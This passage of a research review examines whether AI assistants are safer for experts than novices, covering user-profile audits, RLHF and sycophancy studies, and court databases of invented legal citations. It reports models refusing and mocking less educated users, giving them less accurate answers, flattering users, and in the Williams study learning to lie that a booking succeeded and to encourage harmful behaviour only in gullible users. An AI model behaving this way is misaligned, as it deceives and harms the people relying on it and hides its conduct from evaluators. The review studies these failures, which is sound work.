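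Time limits may matter for the same reason. Ma and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI narrows differences in skill when people are short of time and widens them when they are not. An expert with five minutes may have to accept the assistant's work much as a novice would, because they need more time to use what they know to improve it.

### Knowing a subject and feeling that you know it

Many experiments on "experts" measure how expert people feel. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), for instance, calls participants experts if they rate their own competence highly, and says that this does not mean they have professional expertise. Feeling knowledgeable and being knowledgeable are related, but they should affect safety differently. Knowledge helps people recognise a wrong answer and correct it, whereas feeling knowledgeable may only make them more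 willing to overrule the assistant, whether or not it is wrong.

The tutors may be an example. Without the AI, they were no more accurate than the novices, but they overruled it more often. The researchers suggest that confidence in their expertise was one reason, though they did not measure that confidence. Actual experts can make the same mistake. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites a study in which professional forecasters gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

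*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment with 249 people that tested the effect of overconfidence more directly. Participants who overestimated their own ability tended to reject AI advice that they should have accepted. The experiment also tested a remedy, a tutorial that taught people how good they really were. Among those who had misjudged themselves, it cut the average error in their self-assessments by about a third. But when Liu reanalysed the data, people who had taken the tutorial did no better on questions where the AI was wrong. Someone who knows the limits of their own ability still has to work out which of the assistant's answers are mistaken.

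*Beyond the Steeper Curve* argues that an assistant's detailed, confident explanation can make readers think they understand a subject better than they do, because following an explanation feels much like understanding the subject. A novice could then become more confident without getting better at catching errors.

A doctor's confidence also doesn't necessarily fall when an AI misleads them. In the eardrum study, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 6 for every photograph. On the three photographs where the AI's suggestion was wrong, average accuracy dropped from 41% to 25%, but average confidence stayed at 3.2. This was lower than for the other photographs, so participants had some sense that these cases were difficult, but not that the AI had made their answers worse.

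## Tests of how models treat different users

Trials with people measure the user's mistakes and the model's together. Researchers can also test the model without human participants by asking it the same question and changing only the description of the user. They can then examine separately whether the same answer is riskier for some users and whether some users get worse answers.

### The same answer, scored for different users

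In the first experiment by Kempermann and colleagues, the models had no information about who was asking, so every user got the same reply. To find realistic questions, the researchers collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money. Language models picked out the posts that asked for advice and turned them into questions anyone might ask. The researchers then chose six questions for each of eight themes, such as managing debt.

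The researchers also recruited people with postgraduate degrees and experience in healthcare or financial advice, and asked them to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once.

OpenAI's o3 model judged each reply by estimating how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the reply contained adequate safeguards, then gave it a safety score. The drop from 5 to 3 out of 7 for highly vulnerable people appeared for all three models, on both health and money. For people of medium vulnerability, the profile lowered the health score by about a point but barely changed the financial one.

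Some drop was likely, because the professionals had built several risks into the high-vulnerability profiles. The more useful result is that replies scored without a profile did about as well as those scored for a person with few problems, or slightly worse. A developer who tests an assistant without profiles may therefore be measuring its safety for low-vulnerability users.

The weakest part of the experiment is the judge. The researchers rewrote its instructions several times to fix problems such as a bias towards certain scores, but they never checked it against human experts. The judge may have lowered a score because a profile sounded worrying, whether or not the person's problems made the advice more dangerous. The researchers could have tested this by adding an irrelevant problem to some profiles, such as credit card debt in a question about a sprained ankle. They take the similar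 results across three models as some evidence that the judge is reliable, but a judge with a consistent bias would also produce similar results.

In the second experiment, adding five facts from the profile to the question reversed only about half of the two-point drop for the most vulnerable users. The models may have needed the rest of the profile, or they may have used the five facts poorly. An assistant that asked more questions would help only in the first case. Putting the whole profile in the question would have distinguished between these explanations.

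To isolate the effect of subject knowledge, researchers would have to give the judge pairs of profiles that differ only in that knowledge, such as two people with the same illness, income and family, one of whom is a nurse. Even then, the judge would have to guess what each person would do with the reply, and the simulated patients in the Oxford trial did not predict the behavior of real patients well.

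### Less accurate answers and more refusals

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested three models that were current in 2024: GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They asked each question both with user biographies and without one. The biographies indicated the user's education, level of English or country of origin.

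On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English. The results on the science questions were weaker. Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users, but GPT-4's small drop could be due to chance, and the evidence of a drop for Llama was borderline and limited to less educated users who were also non-native speakers. The models therefore seem to have had the most trouble with questions where the wrong answer is a popular belief, which a user who knows little about the subject may already hold.

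The largest drops were for non-native speakers with little education. Country of origin mattered much less for educated users. GPT-4 and Llama did about equally well for educated people from the United States, Iran and China, although Claude did worse for the Iranians.

Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama refused these users no more often than they refused anyone else. In one refusal, Claude described a question as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users.

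Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of all questions that a model answered correctly, so a refusal lowered accuracy as much as a wrong answer did. Up to about 7 percentage points of Claude's lost accuracy for less educated foreign users could therefore come from extra refusals. Refusing a question that the model answers for someone else is unfair, but the user can see the refusal and look elsewhere, whereas a user who gets a wrong answer may not know it is wrong.

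The biographies probably exaggerate the problem. A language model wrote most of them, and the researchers acknowledge that it relied on stereotypes. Few people introduce themselves to an assistant with a biography, although an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may have similar information about them.

Perez and colleagues (2022) had earlier found a similar pattern, which they called "sandbagging". Their models endorsed more misconceptions when the prompt described the user as very uneducated than when it described them as very educated. According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, that experiment had no baseline, so it could not show whether uneducated users got worse answers than usual or educated users got better ones.

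### What later audits measured

None of the later audits below repeats Poole-Dayan's experiment on newer models. Most also measure something other than accuracy, and an answer can be simpler or more cautious without being wrong.

*Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested how accurately ChatGPT-4o and a medical version of Llama 3 predicted the harmful effects of drugs when the prompt included descriptions of different people. ChatGPT-4o was less accurate when the prompt described a highly educated person. The medical model was also less accurate for people with postgraduate degrees, and more accurate for people with less education or unstable housing. Irrelevant personal details can therefore change a model's accuracy, but less educated people do not always get the worse answers.

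*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how often models refuse harmless requests. When the prompt included one of 15 social or demographic personas, the refusal rate averaged 14.68%, much higher than without one. For one persona, some models never refused and others refused 40% of the time. The tasks included judging whether a text was offensive or polite, so these rates may not apply to advice. Still, if personal details alone can make a model refuse more, comparing a biography of a less educated user with no biography may overstate the effect of education. A biography of an educated user is a fairer comparison.

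**Complexity.** *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested how four models, including GPT-4o, explain science and maths problems to students in India and the United States. Each prompt described the student by traits such as income, caste or race, college and disability. The researchers used standard formulas to measure the reading level of the explanations, which differed by up to 2.55 school grades between the most privileged and most marginalised students. Income affected the reading level in every model. Even at India's elite engineering colleges, students from poor families or oppressed castes got explanations about 0.9 grades simpler than those given to more privileged classmates.

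A simpler explanation might be easier to check and therefore safer for a novice, but it could also leave out something the student needs. Readability formulas cannot distinguish these cases. The clearer problem is that the models chose the level of explanation based on a student's income or caste, neither of which shows what the student understands.

The audit in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) is closer to ordinary use because it relied on real conversations instead of biographies. The researchers added questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics to the end of more than 34,000 conversations between people and language models. They then compared the advice that three open models gave to people from different groups.

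The differences between user groups were small. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342. On yes-or-no questions, the two groups furthest apart got different answers to at most two questions in 50. Differences by education and English proficiency were among the smallest. Advice varied far more between individual conversations, where recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's background did.

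The models may have been unable to tell which users were educated. When the researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a more capable model, to infer each user's education from a conversation, it did no better than random guessing. It was better at recognising how well people knew English. These results suggest that biographies give a model a much stronger signal than one ordinary conversation does. But the audit compared advice between groups without checking whether the advice was correct, so all the groups could have received equally wrong advice. It also doesn't show what a model could infer from months of stored conversations.

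**Quality of writing.** A model can react to how a person writes without inferring anything about their education. Zhou and colleagues had a model translate real Chinese-language requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency. The replies from the models they tested mostly did not repeat spelling and grammar mistakes, but they tended to share a request's limited vocabulary or poor organisation.

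Some of the modest loss of quality may have little to do with English. The test's measure of fluency included how fully the request developed its ideas, and a vague request gives a model less information. The model that scored the replies agreed only moderately with human raters. The test also covered only the first reply, which a user could ask the assistant to improve.

How a person writes can also mislead a model about what they know. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) reports a study in which people took a test with an assistant's help. Novices often copied the exam questions almost word for word, perhaps because they did not know how to break the questions down. Their messages were longer and contained more jargon as a result, which made the novices look like experts. An assistant that adapted to this apparent expertise might give novices short, technical answers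 they could not check.

*When Personalization Misleads* (2026) tested how giving a model a user's history affects what the user learns from it. In its simulation, a small language model played a user who tried to learn the answer to a factual question by talking to a larger model. The simulated users' final answers were 10.5% less accurate on average when the larger model had the user's history. This suggests that personal information can make an assistant a worse teacher even when the information has nothing to do with education. However, real users might ask better questions or notice more mistakes than the small model did.

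### How training could favour errors that people miss

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggested that raters' ignorance might explain their results. The full explanation needs four steps:

1. Someone who does not know the subject compares a convincing wrong answer with a less convincing right one, and prefers the wrong one.
2. A second model, trained to predict people's ratings, learns to give high scores to convincing wrong answers.
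3. The developer trains the assistant to produce answers with higher scores, so it gives more answers of this kind.
4. The assistant learns to give them mainly to users who seem unlikely to notice.

If only the first three happened, the assistant would get worse for everyone, and novices would suffer more because they would catch fewer of the extra errors. But the assistant would have to distinguish between users to produce the pattern Poole-Dayan and colleagues found.

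People probably often fail to penalise errors they cannot see. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), students solved physics problems and got feedback from a language model. About 20% of the feedback contained errors. On average, students rated the correctness of incorrect feedback at 4.0 and of correct feedback at 4.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Only two students mentioned errors in their written comments. Only nine ratings were for incorrect feedback, so the study could have missed a real difference. It also had no physicists for comparison.

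**From ratings to behaviour.** Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training on ratings makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. "RLHF", or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for this kind of training. In a standard version, the chance of each reply changes like this:

New chance of a reply ∝ old chance × e^(*β* × reward)

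The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", the reward is the reply's predicted rating, and *β* measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with a false claim in 30% of its replies, and that the reward doubles the weight of agreeing replies relative to corrections. After training, it will agree 46% of the time (0.6 ÷ 1.3). If *β* is twice as large, the relative weight quadruples instead, and agreement rises to 63% (1.2 ÷ 1.9). If the model had agreed only 1% of the time before training, doubling the weight would raise that to about 2%.

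Training can therefore do the most damage where the model was already unsure whether to correct the user. It can also reduce sycophancy if the reward is higher for corrections. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that many rewards favoured agreement and that this changed the models' behaviour in every setup they tried. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that real ratings differ in how much they favour agreement, so the size of the effect probably varies between developers. The theory does not distinguish raters who know the subject from those who do not.

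**Errors that become more convincing.** *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this training makes wrong answers harder for people to spot. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, they used one reward based on ratings for this task and another based on general ratings from a public website. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people checking code tended to write simple tests.

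People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, or ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it changed how people judged their output:

| Task | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific ratings | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
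| Stories, general ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models that answered questions about stories learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. The programming models produced code that passed simple tests but was harder to read. The students who judged the programs had experience with the language, but this did not fully protect them.

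Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that errors in the training setup caused much of this result. The code cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model never received the story. Training could therefore reward an argument for being persuasive but had little way to reward it for being correct.

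Chandna and colleagues repeated the story task that used general ratings, but they used the full stories and a newer model, and made some other changes. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human judgements or retrain models on the other two tasks. In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, Wen's team defended the setup as realistic because human raters often lack the time to check a long document.

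The original percentages are therefore poor evidence of what happens in ordinary commercial training. The dispute is still relevant to expertise, because a reward model without the story is like a rater who does not know the subject. Both must judge an answer by how convincing it sounds. When the reward model could check answers against the story, the same kind of training made them much more accurate. This suggests that the damage depends on whether the rater or reward model can recognise a correct answer, rather than on the use of ratings in training.

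*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that models became less accurate on TruthfulQA, by an average of 25%, during training to match human preferences. Most of the drop came from supervised fine-tuning, before the models learned from comparisons between answers, so raters who prefer wrong answers can't fully explain it.

### Whether training can single out some users

Training a model on ratings from paid workers is unlikely to teach it which users are easy to fool. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model usually has no information about the worker who will rate its answer. It can learn what persuades raters on average, but it cannot tailor its answer to a particular rater. When users rate replies themselves, for example with a thumbs up, the same person writes the message and judges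 the reply, so the message can give the model clues about what that person will reward.

Williams and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B to produce replies that earned positive feedback from simulated users. In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a trip but got an error message that the user could not see. Users reacted badly when it told them about the error, so the model learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. Training rewarded the lie because users could not detect it. A travel expert would have been no safer, since the hidden error message was the only evidence that the booking had failed.

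In another scenario, users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as drug use, but only 2% of them rewarded the assistant for giving it. The descriptions of these 2% suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while behaving properly with the other 98%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no change because they lacked the cues that set off the harmful replies.

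The usual remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model flagged as harmful helped in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying about success and began talking users out of the trip.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat a small group differently, but gullibility is not the same as lack of knowledge, since a novice may be cautious and an expert may rely too much on an assistant. The descriptions also made the vulnerable users easy to identify. In Neplenbroek's audit, guesses about education were nearly random, which suggests that less educated users would be harder to identify from one ordinary conversation.

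*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Shapira and colleagues cite accounts that blame such problems on giving too much weight to people's short-term preferences. The episode makes it more plausible that feedback can damage a commercial assistant, but it does not show that novices got worse answers than experts.

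None of these studies compares training on experts' ratings with training on novices' ratings. Researchers could do this by training two copies of the same model on the same pairs of answers, one with experts' ratings and the other with novices', and then testing both with the questions and biographies that Poole-Dayan and colleagues used. If novices' ratings cause the unequal answers, the copy trained on them should show a larger gap between its answers to educated and less educated users.

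They would also need to test the model before training it on either group's ratings. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that bias in the training text may contribute to the gap. If a model learned to continue a document as its author would, it might repeat a misconception after a biography of someone with little education, even if no rater had rewarded it for doing so.

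## Records of real use: court filings, usage logs and surveys

In most experiments, researchers choose the questions and know which answers are wrong. Records of ordinary use lack that control, but they show what people do when their own money or health is at stake. Court records are especially useful because lawyers and people without legal training file the same kinds of documents, and both sometimes cite cases that an assistant invented. Opposing parties also have a reason to look for mistakes, and judges may record the ones they find.

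### A database of invented cases

The main record is the AI Hallucination Cases database, which the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he started it in April 2025 because there was little data on how common these hallucinations were. He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags court documents.

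The database includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or at least implied, that someone relied on invented material. Charlotin also includes, as an exception, some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. The database leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not mention.

By 23 November 2026 the database held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries, with the best coverage in the United States, where court records are easier to get. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most cases involve people representing themselves and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 US entries for self-represented people and 587 for lawyers (60% to 40%) in a file it downloaded on 12 October 2026. A year earlier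 the US split was 58% to 42%, so it barely changed while the number of entries grew fivefold.

Lawyers and people who represent themselves make very similar errors. Of the 50 most recent entries in a copy of the database from 30 May 2026, 30 are for self-represented people and 20 are for lawyers. Courts found something fabricated, usually a case that does not exist, in 26 of the 30 and 16 of the 20. Most of the other entries involve false quotations or misstatements of what a real case decided. One entry, *H. C. v. Contreras*, lists both a lawyer and a judge as having used AI. A California appeals court reversed the judgment in that case.

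Self-represented people and lawyers differed more in their penalties than in their errors. Of the 30 self-represented people, 22 received a warning, an admonishment or no recorded penalty. Several lawyers faced referral to a professional regulator, and one in an Oklahoma divorce case also had to pay more than $20,000. But a Florida court barred one self-represented person from filing anything more without a lawyer, which could end the case for someone who can't afford one.

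The number of new entries seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The latest figures will probably rise as Charlotin finds older decisions. The total grew by 150 between 12 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of those additions date from before October.

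### How often each group gets caught

The 60% share does not show that self-represented people are at greater risk, because that depends on how many cases they take part in. Suppose they took part in a third of all cases. Out of every 100 decisions in the database, 60 would come from that third and 40 from the other two-thirds. Per case, self-represented people would appear three times as often:

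(60 ÷ 40) ÷ (⅓ ÷ ⅔) = 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3

Statisticians call this an odds ratio. To replace the invented third with a real figure, we need to know what share of US cases involve someone without a lawyer, which varies enormously between courts.

Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) found that self-represented people took part in 16.8% of federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding prisoners' cases. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026) counted only self-represented plaintiffs and put their share at 22.3% in the last quarter of that year. Most US cases, however, are in state courts. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025) reports that about 75% of the 20 million US civil cases filed each year involve at least one party without a lawyer.

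| Cases used as the comparison | Share with a self-represented party | Odds ratio, using Vaquill's count |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 33% | 3.0 |
| Federal civil cases, fiscal year 2025 | 16.8% | 7.5 |
| Federal civil cases, last quarter of fiscal year 2025 (plaintiffs only) | 22.3% | 5.3 |
| All US civil cases | 75% | 0.5 |

Depending on the comparison, self-represented people appear in the database anywhere from half as often as lawyers to more than seven times as often. None of these comparisons is properly matched, because Vaquill's count mixes federal and state courts.

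Of the 50 entries from May, 21 come from federal district courts, where federal cases start. Twelve of those involve self-represented people and nine involve lawyers. Comparing this with the 16.8% self-represented share of federal cases gives an odds ratio of 6.6. With so few entries, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 15. The comparison is also rough because the database can include prisoners' cases, which the 16.8% figure excludes.

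The 75% figure is a poor match for the state entries. It covers evictions, debt collection and foreclosures, where many defendants never appear and so never file anything that could contain a fake citation. But 17 of the 19 state entries in the same sample come from appeals courts or state supreme courts. Calculating a state ratio would require the share of people who appeal without a lawyer, which neither figure provides.

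The federal comparison is therefore the better guide, and it suggests that self-represented people are caught filing fake citations several times as often per case as lawyers are. The difference would be larger if we counted people instead of cases. Far more lawyers could have filed a fake citation than there are represented cases, because most self-represented plaintiffs face an opponent who has a lawyer.

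### What could explain the difference

Lawyers might appear less often because they catch more of the assistant's errors, but also because they use assistants less, file fewer documents or attract less scrutiny. The odds ratio combines all of these:

Odds ratio ≈ ratio of AI use × ratio of filings per case × ratio of uncaught errors × ratio of recorded findings

Each ratio compares self-represented people with lawyers. The third compares their chances of leaving an invented case in a filing made with AI, and the fourth compares the chances that a court then writes about it. The next table starts from the rough federal ratio of 6.6 and uses hypothetical values for the other factors to show what ratio would remain for uncaught errors.

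| Assumption about self-represented people | AI use | Filings per case | Recorded findings | Left for uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as lawyers in every other way | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.6 |
| More AI use and more scrutiny | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Much more of both | 3 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Less of both | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 26 |

In the third row, lawyers are no better at catching errors than anyone else. In the fourth, they are 26 times better.

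Some evidence suggests that self-represented people use AI for drafting more than lawyers do. Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI-text detector on 200 federal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, from each year. The share it flagged rose from 1.0% for 2023 to 3.5% for 2024, 10.5% for 2025 and 18.0% for the first months of 2026. Their sample leans towards complaints written by lawyers. Cohen-Sasson looked only at complaints by self-represented people, checking for signs of AI drafting such as unusually even sentence lengths and words common in language models' output. The share with strong signs rose by 9.8 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, compared with an average flagged share of about 5% in Shah and Levy's sample from 2023 to 2025. This would suggest that self-represented people use AI about twice as often, but the two studies used different detectors and different kinds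 of cases.

Detectors' results also depend heavily on their settings. In Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California. The researchers then calibrated their method with filings from Charlotin's database, which almost certainly contain AI text, and found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* describes the growth in AI-drafted lawsuits as strongest among people without lawyers.

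Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* raises two further problems with AI detectors. They wrongly flag the writing of non-native English speakers more often, a group likely to include some people without lawyers. They also miss paraphrased AI text, and in one study paraphrasing cut their accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. If lawyers rewrite an assistant's drafts more thoroughly than other people do, detectors will understate how much lawyers use AI. Detectors also can't detect AI use by a lawyer who writes every sentence but asks an assistant to find the cases.

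The number of documents probably explains little of the difference. Shah and Levy counted the entries on each case's docket, which lists everything filed or ordered, over the first 180 days. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases averaged 23.3 entries and cases with lawyers averaged 22.5. However, these counts include court orders and the other side's documents. Documents from self-represented people and from lawyers may also differ in length and in how many cases they cite.

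It is unclear whether judges and opponents watch lawyers or self-represented people more closely. Courts screen self-represented people's complaints for frivolous claims, which might reveal more invented cases, and judges may now expect to find them. But courts also have to read these complaints charitably, so a judge might ignore a fake citation. A judge may be more willing to write about a lawyer's fake citation, because lawyers have a professional duty to check what they sign.

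The database also covers the kind of error for which legal knowledge matters least, since anyone can look up whether a case exists, and free citation-checking tools make that easier. Hicks lists mistakes that are harder to catch. An assistant may cite a real case for a claim it does not support, rely on a decision that a later court overturned, or concede a point that the client did not need to give up. Catching that last mistake takes a lawyer who knows both the client and the case.

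These mistakes look like ordinary legal writing, so a court may treat them as weak argument and never mention AI. The database therefore provides little evidence on whether lawyers catch more of the subtler errors, where their training should help most. If better models invent fewer cases but still make these subtler mistakes, the number of entries could fall faster than the harm.

### Which lawyers get caught

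The 587 US entries for lawyers show that legal training does not reliably prevent even the error that is easiest to check, much as medical training did not stop AI from misleading physicians. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn downloaded the US cases on 9 October 2025 to see which lawyers were getting caught. After she removed duplicates and misclassified entries, 114 cases involving lawyers remained. She then used court records and firms' websites to find out where each lawyer worked.

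Those cases involved 129 firms or government offices. Solo practices made up 50.4% and firms of two to 25 lawyers another 39.5%. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers.

All these people had legal training, which suggests that resources matter as well as knowledge. Pfefferkorn describes lawyers with heavy caseloads, unreliable support staff, health problems and relatives to care for. A lawyer working alone may have nobody to read a brief before it goes to court. In terms of the earlier model, a lawyer can have the skill to catch a fake case but lack the time to check for one.

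But the 90% figure has the same base-rate problem as the 60% figure. If solo and small firms handled 90% of the court work in which lawyers use AI, they would be no more likely than large firms to get caught. If they handled 75%, the odds ratio would be 3. Pfefferkorn notes that small and solo practices dominate the US legal profession, but she does not compare her results with their share of court filings. Large firms may also use different tools, or settle more disputes before filing anything. Some of her figures involve guesswork, because it is unclear whether a lawyer without a website works alone.

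Lack of AI literacy also contributed. Pfefferkorn reports that in many cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. There had already been public warnings. In June 2023, a New York judge in *Mata v. Avianca* fined two lawyers over cases that ChatGPT had invented, and in July 2024 the American Bar Association issued formal guidance on AI. Yet Vaquill counted 14 US entries for lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October. Use of AI also grew over this period, so the warnings may have helped without reducing the total.

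Some lawyers may have trusted their tools because of who sold them. Vaquill found 117 lawyer entries that named a tool. About 57 mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. These figures cannot show which tools are safer, because most entries don't name a tool and nobody knows how often lawyers use each one without a problem.

Lawyers also differ in how they recover from an error. In one Colorado case, a lawyer found the problem before a hearing, did not tell the court and then falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day but had to serve only 90 days. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more open. Training could help here, because a lawyer should know how to correct the record, but embarrassment or fear for a career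 can get in the way.

A lawyer's mistake also affects the client, who never used the assistant. Pfefferkorn points out that some of these clients face criminal charges or could lose their parental rights. A client who hires a lawyer because they don't know the law is unlikely to notice that the lawyer's brief cites an invented case. The client depends on the opponent or the judge to find the error, and may suffer when they do.

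### More people in court without a lawyer

A count of mistakes leaves out the people whom assistants helped. Shah and Levy's data suggest that many people may have been able to go to court only because an assistant wrote their complaint.

From 2005 to 2022, the share of federal civil cases involving someone without a lawyer stayed at about 11%, despite a recession and several waves of litigation. It then rose from 11.4% in fiscal year 2023 to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Nearly all the growth came from people bringing cases rather than defending them, and the number of cases with lawyers stayed about the same.

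The growth was also concentrated in the types of cases where a language model should help most. Shah and Levy grouped case types by how often people represented themselves before ChatGPT. The share rose sharply in types where this was already common, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and barely changed in types where it was rare, such as patent cases. The rise was widespread, with 44 states exceeding their previous peak. This pattern is consistent with AI as a cause, but Shah and Levy do not claim to prove it, because ChatGPT became available everywhere at once and left no comparison group.

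**Outcomes.** If assistants encouraged people to bring hopeless cases, courts should be dismissing a larger share. Shah and Levy found only a small change among cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60% of self-represented people's cases before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, clear losses fell from 19% to 13%, and clear wins stayed below 1%.

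Cohen-Sasson compared complaints filed since ChatGPT's release and found a less encouraging result. He focused on civil rights cases and cases under certain other federal laws, and left out complaints written on court forms. Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of those with strong signs of AI drafting and 53.6% of the others. The AI-flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered. Plaintiffs in these cases did no better when they reached a judgment, winning about three of 47, compared with 28 of 333 in the other cases.

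The two studies are compatible. AI-flagged complaints made up about 18% of the finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison. If the dismissal rate rose by 7.5 percentage points for those complaints alone, the overall rate would rise by only about 1.3 points, which is easy to miss in Shah and Levy's totals.

The AI-flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. But a federal complaint mainly has to give facts that make the claim plausible, and Cohen-Sasson suggests that language models are better at writing legal-sounding prose than at building a case from someone's own circumstances. A lawyer would look for the missing facts, but a layperson could easily mistake the citations for a strong case.

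He offers two other explanations. Assistants may make filing so easy that people bring weaker cases, or sycophantic assistants may convince them that a weak claim is strong. His data can't separate these. The drafting may also not be the cause, because first-time filers may do worse with or without an assistant, and 79% of the AI-flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in his sample before, compared with 70% of the others. His measure also flags some complaints from before ChatGPT existed, so some of the flagged filers probably did not use AI.

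Judges report a benefit that these outcomes don't measure. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that Judge Braswell and many other judges find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on. The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* adds that Braswell still sees errors, but can often follow the arguments better than in filings people write without AI. A clearer complaint can still lose, and might lose sooner if its weakness is easier to see. Judges may also fail to recognise AI in the filings where it worked best or worst, so their impressions can't show how much it helps on average.

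Whether assistants leave these people better off depends on what they would have done otherwise. Quick settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter in the years before ChatGPT to more than 900 in the second quarter of 2025, while quick dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Someone who settled a claim they could never have written themselves probably gained, even if the complaint contained mistakes. If the judge dismissed the case, the person may have lost the $405 filing fee and months of effort, though Cohen-Sasson notes that people can also value having a court hear them.

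### What usage logs can show

Few everyday mistakes lead to a written court decision, so researchers studying them depend more on usage logs, a company's records of what people type and click. These logs cover far more people than any trial and can show whether someone asked a follow-up question, challenged an answer or stopped an agent mid-task.

But a log seldom shows whether the agent's work was right. Suppose an experienced programmer stops an agent in 12 of every 100 tasks and a beginner stops it in 4 (the numbers are invented). The programmer may be catching a larger share of the agent's errors. Or the programmer may be giving the agent harder work, on which it fails three times as often, and the two users could be equally vigilant. The programmer may also be stopping work that was going well. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know which tasks contained an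 error, as they do when they plant errors in an experiment.

A user who never interrupts the agent is just as hard to interpret. They may have stopped paying attention, or they may be waiting to test the finished result. Users often test results in another program, and a patient may phone a pharmacist to check an answer, so the assistant's log would record neither check.

Usage logs can also make it look as if users become more careful with experience when the careless ones have left. Suppose 60 of 100 new users check answers carefully, and half of the other 40 leave after a bad experience. Careful users then make up 60 of the remaining 80, or 75%, although nobody learned anything. Following the same people over time would avoid this problem, but an improvement could still come from better models rather than better supervision. Long experience with an assistant also does not show that someone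 knows medicine or law.

### What surveys add

Surveys can record why people used an assistant and what they did next. KFF, for example, found that about four in ten people who used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional.

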